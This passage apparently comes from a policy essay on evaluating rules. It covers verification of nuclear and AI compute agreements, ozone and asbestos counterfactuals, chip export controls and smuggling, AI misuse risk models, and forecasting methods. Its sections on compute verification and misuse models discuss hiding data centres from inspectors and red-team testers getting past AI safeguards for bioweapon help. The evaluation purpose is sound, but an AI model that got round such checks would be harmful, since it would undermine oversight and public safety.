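Inspectors used the enrichment plant's old operating records to estimate how much weapons-grade uranium it could have produced, and compared that with the amount South Africa had declared. The figures were consistent, within the limits of such old measurements. South Africa also let inspectors interview staff and visit the sites where the weapons programme had operated. This cooperation gave them a much better chance of finding anything that was missing. It was also evidence that the declaration was honest, because a state with something to hide is less likely to open its records.

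The Arms Control Association's *Designing Denuclearization Regimes* treats South Africa and Iraq as opposite extremes of cooperation, but argues that inspectors in both countries needed a "coherent technical picture" of how the whole programme's materials, equipment, people and records fit together. A false declaration has to be consistent with all of these, so inspectors who look for contradictions can expose it even when a search for weapons would fail. One such contradiction in Iraq was the electricity supply at Tarmiya.

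South Africa decided to dismantle its nuclear bombs before it joined the NPT, as the Cold War was ending and the government was preparing to negotiate an end to apartheid. Its later compliance therefore doesn't show that the treaty made it disarm, though anyone who judged the treaty by counting members without weapons would include South Africa as a success. The treaty may have contributed, since joining it offered a way out of diplomatic isolation.

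### Verifying limits on AI

Researchers have proposed several international agreements to limit frontier AI, most of which rely on controlling the specialised chips that developers need. Koopmanschap and Barten (2026), in *How to Catch a GPU*, divide the work into three tasks: monitoring the chips in known data centres, tracking newly made chips, and finding existing chips that someone has hidden. Inspectors failed at the third task in Iraq before 1991, and Koopmanschap and Barten expect this task to fail first for AI too.

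Large data centres are hard to hide because they give off a lot of heat. A facility with 10,000 chips as powerful as Nvidia's H100, a widely used AI chip, draws about 10 megawatts, and its cooling equipment looks too large for the building. With 1,000 chips, the cooling equipment resembles that of a hotel or supermarket. With 100, the facility fits in a 12-metre container. In one test, an automated classifier of satellite images detected every data centre above 10 megawatts and missed all four below that.

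The probability of detection, d, may be close to 90% for a large data centre and below 20% for a small one, though a single small test is weak support for either figure. Intelligence agencies can probably do better than a public classifier, but detection would be harder if a government hid the data centre. Koopmanschap and Barten think nobody could rule out hidden facilities with 10,000 to 100,000 chips.

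A cluster of 10,000 H100s would be large enough to be dangerous. Running at 40% of its top speed, it would take nine or ten months to perform 10^26 operations, the point at which SB 53 starts to cover a model. As developers learn to train equally capable models with less computing, inspectors will need to find smaller clusters.

Inspectors could also check production records, much as they did in South Africa. TSMC makes almost all advanced AI chips, so inspectors could count the chips made and subtract the ones they can find. Researchers have already traced 15.7 million of about 20.2 million AI chips to the companies that own them. Koopmanschap and Barten think most of the others are traceable too, which would leave roughly a million, still enough for a hundred hidden clusters of 10,000 chips each.

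#### Why software is harder

Inspectors can't account for models as they can for chips, because a company can copy a model's weights onto ordinary storage drives in any number of places without removing the original. South Africa could show inspectors the uranium from its dismantled bombs, but no company can prove that it has deleted every copy of a model. Copied files also leave no trace like the one that gases banned by the ozone treaty leave in the atmosphere.

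There is also no instrument that measures how dangerous a model is. *AI Researchers Must Help Lead Arms Control to Mitigate Military AI Risks* (2026) gives an example from the American–Soviet treaty on intermediate-range missiles, which banned the Soviet SS-20 but allowed the SS-25. The two missiles looked identical from outside, so inspectors told them apart by measuring the neutrons from their different warheads. Experts on both sides could check that kind of measurement, but AI researchers have no comparable method that they would all accept as conclusive.

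A treaty limiting computing power would therefore be easier to verify than one limiting dangerous abilities. *Mechanisms to Verify International Agreements About AI Development* (2025) uses limits on training compute for this reason, as a proxy for approving models case by case. But these limits could miss some dangerous models. *Verifying International Agreements on AI* (2025) concentrates on projects that use thousands of advanced chips for months, and accepts that a powerful model might be dangerous even if run on far fewer.

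#### Detecting a violation in time

Detecting a violation too late may be as bad as never detecting it. NTI's *What Is Safeguards Effectiveness?* says an agreement's viability may depend on whether its members can detect a significant violation, how quickly they can detect it, and how they respond.

*Agreements Have a Clock* (Gan, 2026) models two countries that agree to pause frontier AI development when one is six months behind the other. The total supply of computing power keeps doubling every six months during the pause, so a country that secretly restarts can advance faster the longer the pause has lasted. The country that is behind would need 12 months to catch up if it restarted at the beginning of the pause, but less than six months if it restarted after two years.

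Suppose that inspectors have a 90% chance of detecting a secret restart within 12 months, and that the chance is the same every month. Within 5.7 months, Gan's figure for the catch-up time after two years, the chance is only 67%. Finding nothing in 5.7 months therefore gives a likelihood ratio of 3 in favor of compliance, compared with 10 after 12 months.

In Gan's main example, the agreement stops being worth its monitoring costs after about 19 months. Halving those costs extends it to almost 32 months, while doubling them means the two countries would never agree. These figures are illustrations, not forecasts, because they depend on assumed values for the countries' gains and losses. The general point is more secure because it requires only that computing power grows while the speed of detection stays fixed. The nuclear inspection system, by contrast, took decades to build and still has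 significant gaps, according to *Hardware-Level Governance of AI Compute* (2026).

#### Who would sign

Verification can also discourage states from signing, because inspectors may learn military secrets. The political scientists Andrew Coe and Jane Vaynman argue that this is a main reason arms control is so rare. *The Manhattan Trap* (2025) applies their argument to AI. Arms control works best for weapons that inspectors can easily tell apart from civilian technology and that states keep separate from the rest of their economy and armed forces. AI meets neither condition, so the paper predicts that general AI arms control would fail. It gives a treaty banning only superintelligence a better chance, because states might accept some loss of secrecy to avoid so large a danger.

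If Coe and Vaynman are right, the arms-control record is a biased sample because it contains mostly treaties on weapons that states could let others inspect without revealing too much, so its successes may be a poor guide to AI.

*Signed but Not Sealed* (Andersson Sundén, Sánchez García and colleagues, 2026) found some evidence that tough inspections don't drive states away. Across 128 arms-control agreements, those with more verification mechanisms did not have a larger share of states that signed but failed to ratify. If anything, the share was slightly smaller. But this measure leaves out states that never signed, some of which may have objected to inspections. Andersson Sundén and colleagues also warn that AI differs because the rules bind private companies, which, unlike armies, can move to a country with laxer rules.

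Private companies employ many people who can leave, which gives inspectors one advantage. Much of what the world learned about the Soviet and Iraqi programmes came from insiders such as Pasechnik and Kamel. SB 53 protects employees who report serious dangers, which may give California a better chance of learning about a violation than anything developers have to publish. But a small hidden project would employ few people, and each of them might have a lot to lose by reporting it.

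Governments could measure the chance of detecting a violation before they rely on it. One team could hide data centres of various sizes, or run forbidden training on monitored chips, while a second team that didn't know the details tried to detect the violations. The results would be rough because, as with ten quiet years, catching all ten of ten attempts would still be consistent with a 26% chance of missing the next one. The chance of a miss might be higher still against a government that had spent years learning how to hide.

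## Modelling the world without the rule

Inspections can show whether people obeyed a rule, but not what they would have done without it. Synthetic control estimates this from places without the rule, but for some rules no such places exist. For example, every country has joined the treaty that protects the ozone layer, and they all share one atmosphere. In such cases, researchers can use a model of how the rule affects harm to calculate what would have happened without it.

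Modellers run the same model twice from the same starting point, once with the rule and once without it, and subtract one result from the other. Because only the rule differs between the runs, this is a perfect experiment, but only inside the model. Goyal, Chandrasekharan and colleagues (2026) make this point in *From Plausible to Causal* about simulated online communities, in which language models write the users' posts and researchers try out moderation rules. They would call a simulator good enough if it gives roughly the right rate of harm both with and without the rule. But once a rule applies everywhere, researchers can observe only the rate with the rule. The estimate of the rate without it depends on the mechanism in the model, so the best check is to test each link in that mechanism separately.

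### The ozone layer

Chlorofluorocarbons (CFCs) are gases that manufacturers once used in refrigerators, spray cans and foam. In 1974 the chemists Mario Molina and Sherwood Rowland proposed that CFCs could destroy ozone, which absorbs most of the sun's harmful ultraviolet radiation. Governments agreed the Montreal Protocol in 1987 and later tightened it until it phased out nearly all CFC production. The chain from production to disease has five links:

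1. Factories make CFCs, which leak into the air, sometimes decades later, as products wear out.
2. CFCs build up, because almost nothing in the lower atmosphere breaks them down. A molecule of CFC-11, one of the most common, lasts about 50 years on average.
3. High in the atmosphere, ultraviolet light splits off their chlorine, which destroys ozone and is then free to attack again (Cl + O₃ → ClO + O₂, then ClO + O → Cl + O₂).
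4. Thinner ozone lets more ultraviolet radiation reach the ground.
5. The radiation damages skin cells, and some of the damage causes cancer decades later.

Scientists could check the early links in the causal chain without waiting for the cancers to appear. In 1987 a NASA research plane flew into the ozone hole over Antarctica and found that ozone fell sharply where chlorine monoxide (ClO) rose. By the mid-1990s measurements from monitoring stations showed that the amount of CFC-11 in the air had begun to fall. In 2016 Susan Solomon and colleagues reported that the Antarctic hole was starting to heal. Evidence of falling CFC-11 therefore came within about a decade of the treaty, while evidence of ozone recovery took about three decades.

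*What would have happened to the ozone layer...* (Newman, Oman and colleagues, 2009) simulates a "world avoided" in which production of CFCs and similar chemicals grows by 3% a year. In the simulation, 17% of the world's ozone is gone by 2020 and 67% by 2065, compared with 1980. By 2060, the radiation that causes sunburn has more than doubled in summer across the northern mid-latitudes.

In this simulation, ozone in the tropical lower stratosphere holds steady until about 2053, then falls almost to zero within five years. Extending a trend line would not have predicted this collapse. The model predicts it because it includes chemical reactions that scientists had already observed in the Antarctic ozone hole, and the simulated tropical air eventually becomes cold enough for them.

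The model's chemistry is much more secure than its assumption that production would keep growing by 3% a year. At that rate, production grows tenfold in the 78 years from the treaty to 2065. Governments would surely have acted as the damage grew, and the United States had already banned CFCs in most spray cans in 1978. The economists James Murdoch and Todd Sandler argued in 1997 that countries' early cuts were consistent with each acting in its own interest, without needing a treaty. The 67% figure is therefore the difference between regulation and nearly eight decades of inaction, and the treaty's own effect is probably smaller.

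In 2015, Martyn Chipperfield and colleagues reduced this problem by estimating only what the treaty had achieved by 2013, which left less time for errors in the assumed growth to compound. They calculated that without the treaty, the Antarctic ozone hole would have been 40% larger by then, and ozone loss over northern mid-latitudes would have more than doubled, to about 15%.

In 1996, Harry Slaper and colleagues modelled how limits on CFCs would affect skin cancer. In their model, the rate of skin cancer could quadruple by 2100 with no restrictions and double under the original treaty, which only halved CFC production. Under stricter terms agreed in 1992, the increase would peak at almost 10% around 2060. A model can therefore show that a rule is too weak decades before patients fall ill. A simple before-and-after count of cases would make the treaty look like a failure, because skin cancer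 has become more common in many countries since 1987 for other reasons, such as ageing populations and sunny holidays.

#### The missing CFC-11

Governments had reported almost no production of CFC-11 since 2006. In 2018 Stephen Montzka, of the American government's atmospheric research agency, and colleagues reported that the gas was disappearing from the air too slowly for that to be true. The calculation behind this is simple:

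emissions = amount destroyed in the atmosphere − fall in the total amount

Scientists know roughly how much CFC-11 is destroyed by sunlight each year. After 2012 its concentration fell only about half as fast as before, so somebody had to be emitting more. Montzka's team estimated that annual emissions had risen by about 13,000 tonnes, or a quarter.

Campaigners then found Chinese foam factories using the gas. In 2019 Matthew Rigby and colleagues used measurements from stations in South Korea and Japan to trace at least 40% to 60% of the increase to eastern China. Chinese authorities cracked down, and by 2019 global emissions had fallen back to about their earlier level.

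The monitoring passed this test because it didn't depend on governments' reports and the model predicted the decline precisely enough for a fairly small violation to be detectable. But scientists took more than five years to report the violation, and they never located all of the extra emissions, partly because much of the world was too far from any monitoring station.

### Asbestos in Sweden

A rule sometimes benefits the people it protects long before total harm falls. Asbestos, a fibrous mineral once common in buildings and ships, causes mesothelioma, a cancer that usually kills within a year of diagnosis. According to *The Tale of Asbestos in Sweden 1972–1986*, the disease often appears 35 to 40 years or more after exposure. Sweden restricted asbestos in stages from the mid-1970s and banned it in 1982, but the total number of new cases a year showed no sign of falling before 2014.

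*Pleural mesothelioma in Sweden* (1999) found that men's rates of this cancer were still rising from one generation to the next, and put the earliest date for judging the country's asbestos restrictions at about 2005. Anyone who judged the restrictions by the number of cases after twenty years would have concluded that they had failed.

Järvholm and Burdorf (2015), in *Emerging evidence that the ban on asbestos use...*, found the ban's effect by comparing Swedes born between 1955 and 1979, who generally started work after asbestos use had fallen, with those born in the 1940s, who started before. After adjusting for age, the rate of mesothelioma was 84% lower among men in the later group, with a 95% confidence interval of 75% to 89%. Among women it was 53% lower, with a much wider interval of 3% to 77%. Atlas of Science's *Ban of asbestos has saved lives* adds that the later group had 35 cases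 between 1988 and 2012, compared with about 155 expected at the earlier group's rates.

The assumed counterfactual is that without the restrictions, the younger Swedes would have faced the same risk as the older ones. This may overstate the effect of the restrictions, because some employers would have stopped using asbestos anyway as its dangers became known. It may also understate the effect, because the older group was only about 25 to 35 when asbestos use fell, so the restrictions cut short its exposure too. Without them, both groups would probably have had more disease.

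*Occupation and mesothelioma in Sweden* (2016) followed 6.78 million people until 2009 and found no clear effect of the 1982 ban. The two results are compatible, because cases among people exposed before the ban can easily hide a fall in cases among younger workers.

Evaluators of AI laws could use the same design by treating models as generations. They could compare incidents per million hours of use for models released before and after a law took effect, at the same number of months after release. The comparison would be less reliable than Sweden's because a model released in 2027 will probably be far more capable than one released in 2025, whereas young workers' bodies in 1980 were much like those of young workers in 1965.

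### China's computing power

The American chip export controls have the most detailed counterfactual estimates of any AI rule. The controls are meant to leave China with fewer advanced chips and so less computing power. That should slow its AI developers, and in turn limit what its government and armed forces can do with AI. As with ozone, the early steps in this chain are much easier to study than the last one.

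AI Frontiers' *How US Export Controls Have (and Haven't) Curbed Chinese AI* (2025) describes what might have happened without controls on chipmaking tools. SMIC, China's leading chipmaker, would have received its first extreme-ultraviolet machine, which prints the finest circuits, in 2019 if the Dutch government had not blocked the sale under American pressure. The article argues that SMIC would then have bought many more and become the second-largest maker of advanced AI chips, after Taiwan's TSMC. With the controls in place, the US commerce secretary expected Huawei, whose chips SMIC makes, to produce only 200,000 AI chips in 2025.

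The blocked sale plausibly held SMIC back, but putting it in second place means guessing how quickly it would have mastered the machines and how much the Chinese government would have spent. The present gap is better established. The Council on Foreign Relations' *China's AI Chip Deficit* assumes that Huawei makes four times as many chips as the commerce secretary expected in 2025, and five times that number in 2027. Its output of computing power would still fall from 5% of Nvidia's to 2%. Epoch AI, a research organisation that tracks AI computing, estimates less than 4% for 2026 and says the immediate bottleneck is a shortage of high-bandwidth memory, which AI chips need.

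#### Legal sales

The Institute for Progress, an American think tank, modelled what would happen if the United States let Nvidia sell China its H200 chip, an older but still powerful design. The institute's *Should the US Sell Hopper Chips to China?* (2025) estimates that, without exports or smuggling, the United States would get 21 to 49 times as much of the computing power produced in 2026 as China. Unlimited H200 sales would cut that advantage to between 1.2 and 6.7 times. The ranges are wide partly because nobody knew how many chips China would buy, or how much developers would use a faster, less precise kind of arithmetic that only the newest chips support.

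The American government approved such sales in December 2025, which allowed a partial test of the model. In March 2026, IFP's *When Do More AI Chips for China Mean Fewer for the United States?* (2026) estimated that the new rule could permit exports of up to a million chips. Records released by a House committee in November list more than 879,000 chips as "Approved, not shipped", according to EconoTimes' *U.S. Records Show Approvals for More Than 879,000 AI Chips for China* (2026).

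The records don't confirm that any of those chips reached China. IFP had expected Chinese companies to buy large numbers of H200s because no Chinese chip was as good. But the Chinese government may limit purchases, as it did with the H20, a weaker Nvidia chip, after the United States lifted its own restrictions in July 2025. A model of a world without the American rule will therefore exaggerate the rule's effect if it ignores possible Chinese limits and assumes China would buy every chip it could.

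#### Smuggling

Smuggling makes the controls less effective, and it is hard to measure because smugglers hide what they do. Epoch AI's *Diversion and resale* (2026) estimates that smugglers had brought computing power equal to 660,000 of Nvidia's H100 chips into China by the end of 2025, with a 90% range from 290,000 to 1.6 million. The middle estimate would be about a third of China's total.

Epoch AI reached this figure in two ways. The first started from indictments and press investigations, which allege that nearly 300,000 H100-equivalents were smuggled. The researchers lowered that number to allow for false allegations and chips that never arrived, then raised it to allow for undetected smuggling, which gave about 530,000. The second multiplied the number of Chinese dealers by the number of chips each might sell in a year, which gave about 700,000.

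The most important input, the share of smuggling that investigators have detected, is a guess. Epoch AI assumes it is about a quarter but considers anything from 10% to 80% plausible, based partly on detection rates for tax evasion and corporate fraud. If 150,000 of the reported chips really reached China, the total number smuggled would be about 190,000 at an 80% detection rate and 1.5 million at 10%.

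Other estimates are similar but not independent. The Center for a New American Security (CNAS, 2025) estimated that about 140,000 chips were smuggled in 2024. Epoch AI borrowed part of that model, and the newsletter ChinaTalk started from the CNAS figure to estimate 452,000 H100-equivalents through 2025. If CNAS misjudged the number of chips per dealer, the error would affect all three.

Customs data are a better check because they come from a different source. Epoch AI's *Geopolitics of AI* reports that China recorded $3.8 billion of server imports from Malaysia in 2024 and 2025, while Malaysia recorded $0.6 billion of exports to China. The gap is consistent with more than $3 billion of smuggled chips, though customs records can disagree for reasons other than smuggling.

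Estimates of China's total computing power vary too. ChinaTalk's *How Much Compute Does China Have?* reports about 2.7 million H100-equivalents from adding up supplies, including an estimate of what Chinese companies rent from Western cloud providers. A second calculation, based on how much computing Chinese AI services need, gave 2.8 million. The agreement adds limited support because the second author had already seen the first figure and admits to more guesswork. Epoch AI's smuggling estimate leaves out computing rented abroad, which is generally legal. A new American rule described in CyberScoop's *Commerce moves to place new restrictions on sale of AI chips abroad* (2026) restricts sales to some overseas data centres more tightly, so a count of chips inside China could miss part of its effect.

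The controls may also have made their own effects harder to measure. *Trends in AI Supercomputers* (2025) suggests that they gave Chinese owners a reason to keep their machines secret, particularly any containing smuggled chips. Its database covers only 10% to 20% of China's AI computing power, although that share did not fall noticeably after the controls began.

#### Slowed or spurred?

Chinese developers have less computing power than they want, but it is much less clear that this has made their models worse. DeepSeek's founder, Liang Wenfeng, said in 2024 that chip bans were a bigger problem than money. Yet AI Frontiers concluded in July 2025 that the chip controls had not seriously slowed improvements in Chinese models, because their test scores were close to those of American ones. It suggested that the shortage might matter more for serving large numbers of users.

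Similar scores don't prove that the controls had no effect. The AI Futures Project's *Why America Wins* tentatively estimates that computing power costs Chinese companies about 60% more than it would without sanctions. If the computing power used for leading models doubles every six months, a company that gets 1.6 times less for its money reaches any given level about four months late:

log₂(1.6) × 6 months ≈ 4 months

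A four-month delay could matter to a government that cares about being first, but it would be hard to separate from the effects of other differences between Chinese and American companies. The calculation also leaves out better algorithms, which could shorten the delay.

Some researchers think the controls have strengthened Chinese AI in other ways. Jin, Kunievsky and colleagues (2026), in *U.S. Technological Containment and the Rise of China's Open AI Ecosystem*, counted how often developers "forked" open-source language-model projects on GitHub, meaning they copied a project in order to modify it. Around major American policy announcements, weekly forks per project rose by 0.143 for projects associated with China and by 0.012 for those associated with the United States. The gap was widest around controls that directly restricted chips. Chinese research also shifted towards methods that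 need less computing.

This is reasonable evidence that Chinese developers adapted, but weak evidence that the controls caused the whole shift. OpenAI released ChatGPT less than two months after the October 2022 controls and didn't offer it in China, which gave Chinese developers another reason to turn to open models. China's government had also promoted open-source technology for years. And a country can share its models more openly while still progressing more slowly than it would have with more chips.

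The longer-run objection to export controls is that shortages encourage China to build its own chip industry. *How Much Progress Has There Been in NVIDIA Datacenter GPUs?* (2026) says that export controls have historically had limited success in stopping technology from spreading in the long run. IFP replies that China would pursue self-sufficiency whatever the United States sold it. If IFP is right, the controls add little to that effort. If it is wrong, they may delay China for a few years but leave it with a stronger chip industry, and an evaluator who looked only at the first few years would wrongly judge them a success.

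There is strong evidence that the controls reduced China's supply of computing power, but little evidence for or against an effect on Chinese models. None of these estimates measures whether the controls made anyone safer.

### Models of AI misuse

Risk models for AI misuse try to extend the chain all the way to harm. A simple one multiplies three numbers:

expected yearly harm = attempts per year × chance that an attempt succeeds × harm per success

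Modellers estimate the expected harm with and without a safeguard, and the difference is the safeguard's estimated effect. In 2025, Luca Righetti of GovAI published a pilot estimate for bioterrorism. He assumed that AI adds ten percentage points to the chance that someone with a science degree could make a virus as complex as influenza. The yearly chance of a lone attacker causing an epidemic might then rise from 0.15% to 1.0%, which would mean about 12,000 more deaths a year on average. If a safeguard kept half of these attackers from getting AI's help, it would save about 6,000 lives a year on average, although nearly every year would pass without such an epidemic, with or without the safeguard.

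The "half" in that example is an assumption, but Joshua Clymer and colleagues described in 2025 how a developer could estimate it. Testers try to get forbidden help from the AI model, and the developer records how much effort they need to get past the safeguards. The developer then uses a risk model to estimate how many attackers would give up and how much less the others would achieve. If somebody finds an easier way around the safeguards after release, the developer can update the effort figure and see how much the estimated risk has risen.

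SaferAI, the nonprofit that graded companies' safety frameworks, built nine models of cyberattacks in the same year. Each breaks an attack into steps and estimates how AI changes the number of attackers, how often they attack, how often they succeed and how much damage they do. The models start from AI systems' scores on hacking tests. Human experts, and language models prompted to answer as experts would, then estimated what those scores meant for real attacks.

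The inputs to models like these vary greatly in quality:

| Input | Basis |
|---|---|
| AI scores on hacking or biology tests | Measured, but tests differ from real attacks |
| Effort needed to get past safeguards | Measured, for the testers a company hires |
| How much AI helps a beginner | Measured in a few trials, for parts of the task |
| Frequency and cost of ordinary cyberattacks | Partly measured, because many victims don't report them |
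| Number of people who would attempt a biological attack | Guessed from very few past cases |
| Share of blocked attackers who would switch to another model | Guessed |
| Deaths from a successful biological attack | Modelled, with a very wide range |

Even a measured input can mislead a modeller if it is a measurement of the wrong thing. In 2025, Anthropic tested its Claude Opus 4 model by asking people to write plans for acquiring a biological weapon. Those who used the model scored 63% on average, compared with 25% for those who had only the internet. A few months later, the research organisation Active Site had 153 beginners do laboratory work similar to some of the steps in making a virus. About 5% of those with AI models and 7% of those with only the internet completed the core tasks, and the difference was not significant. A modeller would conclude from the first result that blocking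 AI help matters a great deal, but might conclude from the second that it hardly matters. Both trials used models that are now more than a year old.

Uncertainty grows when modellers multiply guesses. If a model multiplies four independent inputs, each of which could be three times too high or too low, the typical error in the product is a factor of 3^√4, or nine, in either direction. The top of that range is 81 times the bottom, so the model is too uncertain to settle whether a safeguard is worth an expensive delay.

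It can say more about the percentage by which a safeguard lowers the risk, because any input that is the same with and without the safeguard cancels out. Nobody needs to know how many people an epidemic would kill to estimate that a safeguard prevents half of such epidemics. But the percentage still depends on what blocked attackers do next. If a developer's safeguards stop 90% of attackers and 60% of those simply use another company's model, the safeguards prevent only 36% of the attacks:

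0.9 × (1 − 0.6) = 0.36

Cyberattacks are common enough to test some of these models against actual losses. SaferAI or an insurer could use a model to predict next year's losses from one kind of attack, with and without a given safeguard, and compare the predictions with insurance claims from companies that did and didn't have it. For biological attacks, researchers can check only the early inputs, such as how much AI helps a beginner in a laboratory. They have no observation like the flight into the ozone hole to confirm the link between that help and an epidemic.

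## Forecasts, expert surveys and market prices

Anyone who models AI misuse has to guess some of the inputs, such as how many people would attempt a biological attack. Researchers can also skip the model and ask skilled forecasters how likely a disaster is with and without a rule. They can get answers within weeks, before the rule has taken effect, but finding out whether those answers are any good is much harder.

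### Conditional forecasts

A conditional forecast estimates how likely one event is if another happens. To judge a bill, a researcher might ask forecasters for the chance of an AI catastrophe if the bill passes and the chance if it fails, then subtract one from the other. The difference can be a misleading estimate of the bill's effect, and can even have the wrong sign.

Suppose a forecaster is certain that a bill would halve the risk, but doesn't know how dangerous AI will be next year. There is a 50% chance that the danger will be high, which means a 4% risk of catastrophe without the bill, and a 50% chance that it will be low, which means 0.5%. Legislators will see alarming incidents if the danger is high, so they will pass the bill 80% of the time in that case and 20% of the time otherwise. News that the bill had passed would therefore raise the chance that the danger is high from 50%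 to 80%. The forecaster's honest answers are:

if the bill passes: 0.8 × 2% + 0.2 × 0.25% = 1.65%

if the bill fails: 0.2 × 4% + 0.8 × 0.5% = 1.2%

The bill appears to raise the risk by more than a third, although the forecaster believes it would cut the average risk from 2.25% to about 1.13%. Karger, Monrad and colleagues (2021), in *Reciprocal Scoring*, give a similar example from COVID-19. Governments were most likely to require masks where many people were dying, so a forecaster could expect more deaths with a mandate than without one and still believe that masks save lives.

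The economist Robin Hanson proposed using betting markets to guide policy, an idea he calls futarchy. Traders bet on an outcome in two markets, one for each possible decision, and the organisers cancel the bets on the decision that isn't made. The pseudonymous blogger Dynomight objects in *Futarchy's fundamental flaw* that the prices measure what people would expect after learning of a decision, which isn't the same as what the decision would cause.

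Letting the market make the decision doesn't solve this. Dynomight imagines a coin A that lands heads 60% of the time and a trick coin B that has a 59% chance of always landing heads and otherwise always lands tails. Traders buy contracts that pay $1 for heads, and the organisers flip only the coin with the higher final price. Coin A is more likely to land heads, but a trader who expects to learn which version coin B is before trading ends should pay more for B. If B turns out to be the tails version, its price will collapse, and the organisers will cancel its market and refund the trader. When Bolton Bailey ran a real market of this kind, traders bid B far above A until Bailey revealed which version it was.

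In *Futarchy's Minor Flaw*, Hanson accepts that such prices are biased and attributes the bias to information that comes out after traders set the price but before anyone makes the decision. He would let people with inside knowledge of the decision trade, and would announce the decision's timing just beforehand so that no new information could come out in between. This might suit a company's board, but it is hard to imagine for a state law, because a governor's staff would have to bet on bills the governor was about to sign.

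Karger and colleagues instead ask forecasters to assume that the government adopts the policy immediately, with everything else as it is today. A researcher could also give a reason for the law's passage that is unrelated to the danger. In California, for example, a bill becomes law if the governor neither signs nor vetoes it in time, so the researcher could ask forecasters to assume that the governor missed the deadline. Forecasters would then have no reason to infer from the law's passage that AI has become more dangerous. But their answers may not apply to a law that passes in the usual way, with more political support and perhaps stricter enforcement.

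Randomising some decisions also works, because traders can't infer anything about the danger from the outcome of a lottery. A regulator could decide one case in a hundred by lottery and let bets stand only in those cases. Traders would get their money back 99% of the time, so the stakes would have to be about a hundred times larger to give them the same reason to do research. Lotteries are more realistic for small enforcement decisions, such as which companies to inspect, than for statutes.

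### Telling 1% from 0.5%

Even a well-worded question is of little use if nobody can tell good forecasters from bad ones. Suppose the true chance of an event is 1%, and one forecaster says 1% while another says 0.5%. That difference is as large as the effect of a rule that halves the risk. How many questions like this would it take to find out which forecaster is better?

A common way to grade forecasts is the logarithmic score, which is the natural logarithm of the probability that the forecaster gave to what actually happened. Higher is better, and forecasters maximise their expected score by giving their honest estimate. The better forecaster's lead on a single question is:

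if the event happens: ln(0.01) − ln(0.005) = 0.693

if it does not: ln(0.99) − ln(0.995) = −0.00504

The better forecaster usually falls slightly behind, then gains a lot when the rare event occurs. Averaging over both cases gives the expected lead per question:

0.01 × 0.693 − 0.99 × 0.00504 ≈ 0.00194

The lead varies from question to question with a standard deviation of about 0.0695, some 36 times the average. Over n independent questions the expected lead grows in proportion to n, while the typical effect of luck grows only with its square root. For the better forecaster to have a 95% chance of being ahead:

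n = (1.645 × 0.0695 / 0.00194)² ≈ 3,500

A conventional significance test with 80% power would need about 10,000 questions on rare events to tell the better of two forecasters from the worse. After only 100 questions, there is a 37% chance that none of the events has happened, which would put the worse forecaster ahead. On ordinary questions, such as those about elections and prices, 100 is roughly enough to separate consistently accurate forecasters from lucky ones, according to *The Forecasting Proficiency Test*.

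Nobody can write 3,500 independent questions about AI catastrophes, because outcomes for different companies in the same year would share most of their causes, and asking one question a year would take 3,500 years. Forecasters could practise on other rare events, such as bankruptcies or large earthquakes, but skill at those may not carry over to AI. Conditional forecasts have a further problem, because when forecasters estimate the risk both if a bill passes and if it fails, only one of the two estimates can be scored.

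### Reciprocal scoring

Karger and colleagues proposed a way to reward accuracy on questions that nobody can resolve. Organisers recruit people with strong forecasting records, divide them into two groups that can't communicate, and pay each person according to how close their forecast is to the other group's median. If everyone expects the other group to look carefully for the truth, the best way to predict its answer is to do the same.

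They tested this on ten questions that would have answers within weeks, such as the oil price and the number of COVID-19 cases in New York on June 30, 2021. They randomly assigned 1,284 people to three groups. People in the first group could win a prize for being close to the real outcome. Those in the second could win one for being close to the forecasts of a panel of "superforecasters", people who had been exceptionally accurate in earlier tournaments. The third group's prizes went to people drawn at random. The first two groups were about equally accurate, and both did better than the third. On a stricter measure that also included how well people judged their own uncertainty, those predicting the panel did slightly worse than those predicting the outcome.

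This is good evidence that asking people to predict the answers of skilled forecasters can motivate careful work. But the superforecasters on the panel were themselves competing to predict the real outcomes, so their answers would be scored against what happened. When a question can never be resolved, the two groups are only trying to match each other, and neither can be scored against a real outcome.

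The second study applied the method to questions whose answers could not be checked. In August 2020, two teams of about a dozen proven forecasters estimated American COVID-19 deaths with no change in policy and under 13 hypothetical policies or packages. The teams ranked these options very similarly by lives saved (correlation 0.83). Both favoured a package of a mask mandate, free masks and a three-week stay-at-home order, which would have saved more than 40,000 lives in 2020 according to the combined forecast.

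The teams agreed but were badly wrong about the number of deaths. Their combined median was 280,000 for 2020 and 110,000 for 2021. The real figures were almost 379,000 for 2020 and about 317,000 for the first nine months of 2021. Their ranking of policies could still be right, and later studies supported parts of it, such as the low value of banning only large gatherings. But the death forecasts show that two independent groups can share an error, because they read the same news and use the same models. Reciprocal scoring can't penalise an error that both groups make, and a forecaster who noticed it would earn more by going along with it. In a survey afterwards, 7 of 19 participants said they had sometimes reported something other than their exact beliefs, though usually not by much.

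People can also misread this kind of forecast. The Longitudinal Expert AI Panel (LEAP), a three-year survey described in the Forecasting Research Institute's *Introducing LEAP*, asked its members what share of the panel would call AI progress "rapid" at the end of 2030. The average answer was 23%, which the institute originally reported as the probability of rapid progress. *A major flaw in the Forecasting Research Institute's...* (2025) pointed out that the share and the probability are different. Someone certain that progress will be moderate may still expect 23% of the panel to call it rapid. The institute corrected its report.

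*Improving Judgments of Existential Risk* (Karger, Atanasov and Tetlock, 2022) proposes using reciprocal scoring to compare measures for reducing extreme risks. For AI rules, it would be safest to pair panels that have different sources and assumptions, such as security officials and machine-learning engineers. Agreement between them would be stronger evidence than agreement between two groups of superforecasters, though the forecasts would still not have been checked against real outcomes.

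### RAND's panel on AI law

In a Delphi study, experts answer the same questions anonymously over several rounds and read one another's reasons between rounds. *Legal and Policy Approaches to Mitigate Catastrophic Harms from AI* (Romanosky, Treyger and Alhajjar, 2026) reports a Delphi study that RAND ran in January and February 2025. Over three rounds, 24 American experts in AI technology and policy assessed 11 categories of legal and policy measures that might lead developers to reduce the risk of catastrophe.

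The experts were not very optimistic about any of the policies, and they became more sceptical about feasibility over successive rounds. They thought the most promising were incentives to find and disclose risks, and voluntary safety standards, and the least promising were mandatory audits, mandatory safety standards and government restrictions on who may develop or use AI. They also thought Congress was unlikely to pass comprehensive measures within five to ten years.

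This study is weak evidence that AI rules do little, because the experts were judging how desirable and feasible the measures were. A rule that would work very well if Congress passed it is not feasible if Congress won't pass it. Views on feasibility also go out of date quickly. Illinois made annual audits mandatory less than eighteen months after the survey, although the experts' doubts about federal action have held up so far. To learn about effects, researchers would have to ask how much each measure would reduce the risk if it were in force.

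### The Existential Risk Persuasion Tournament

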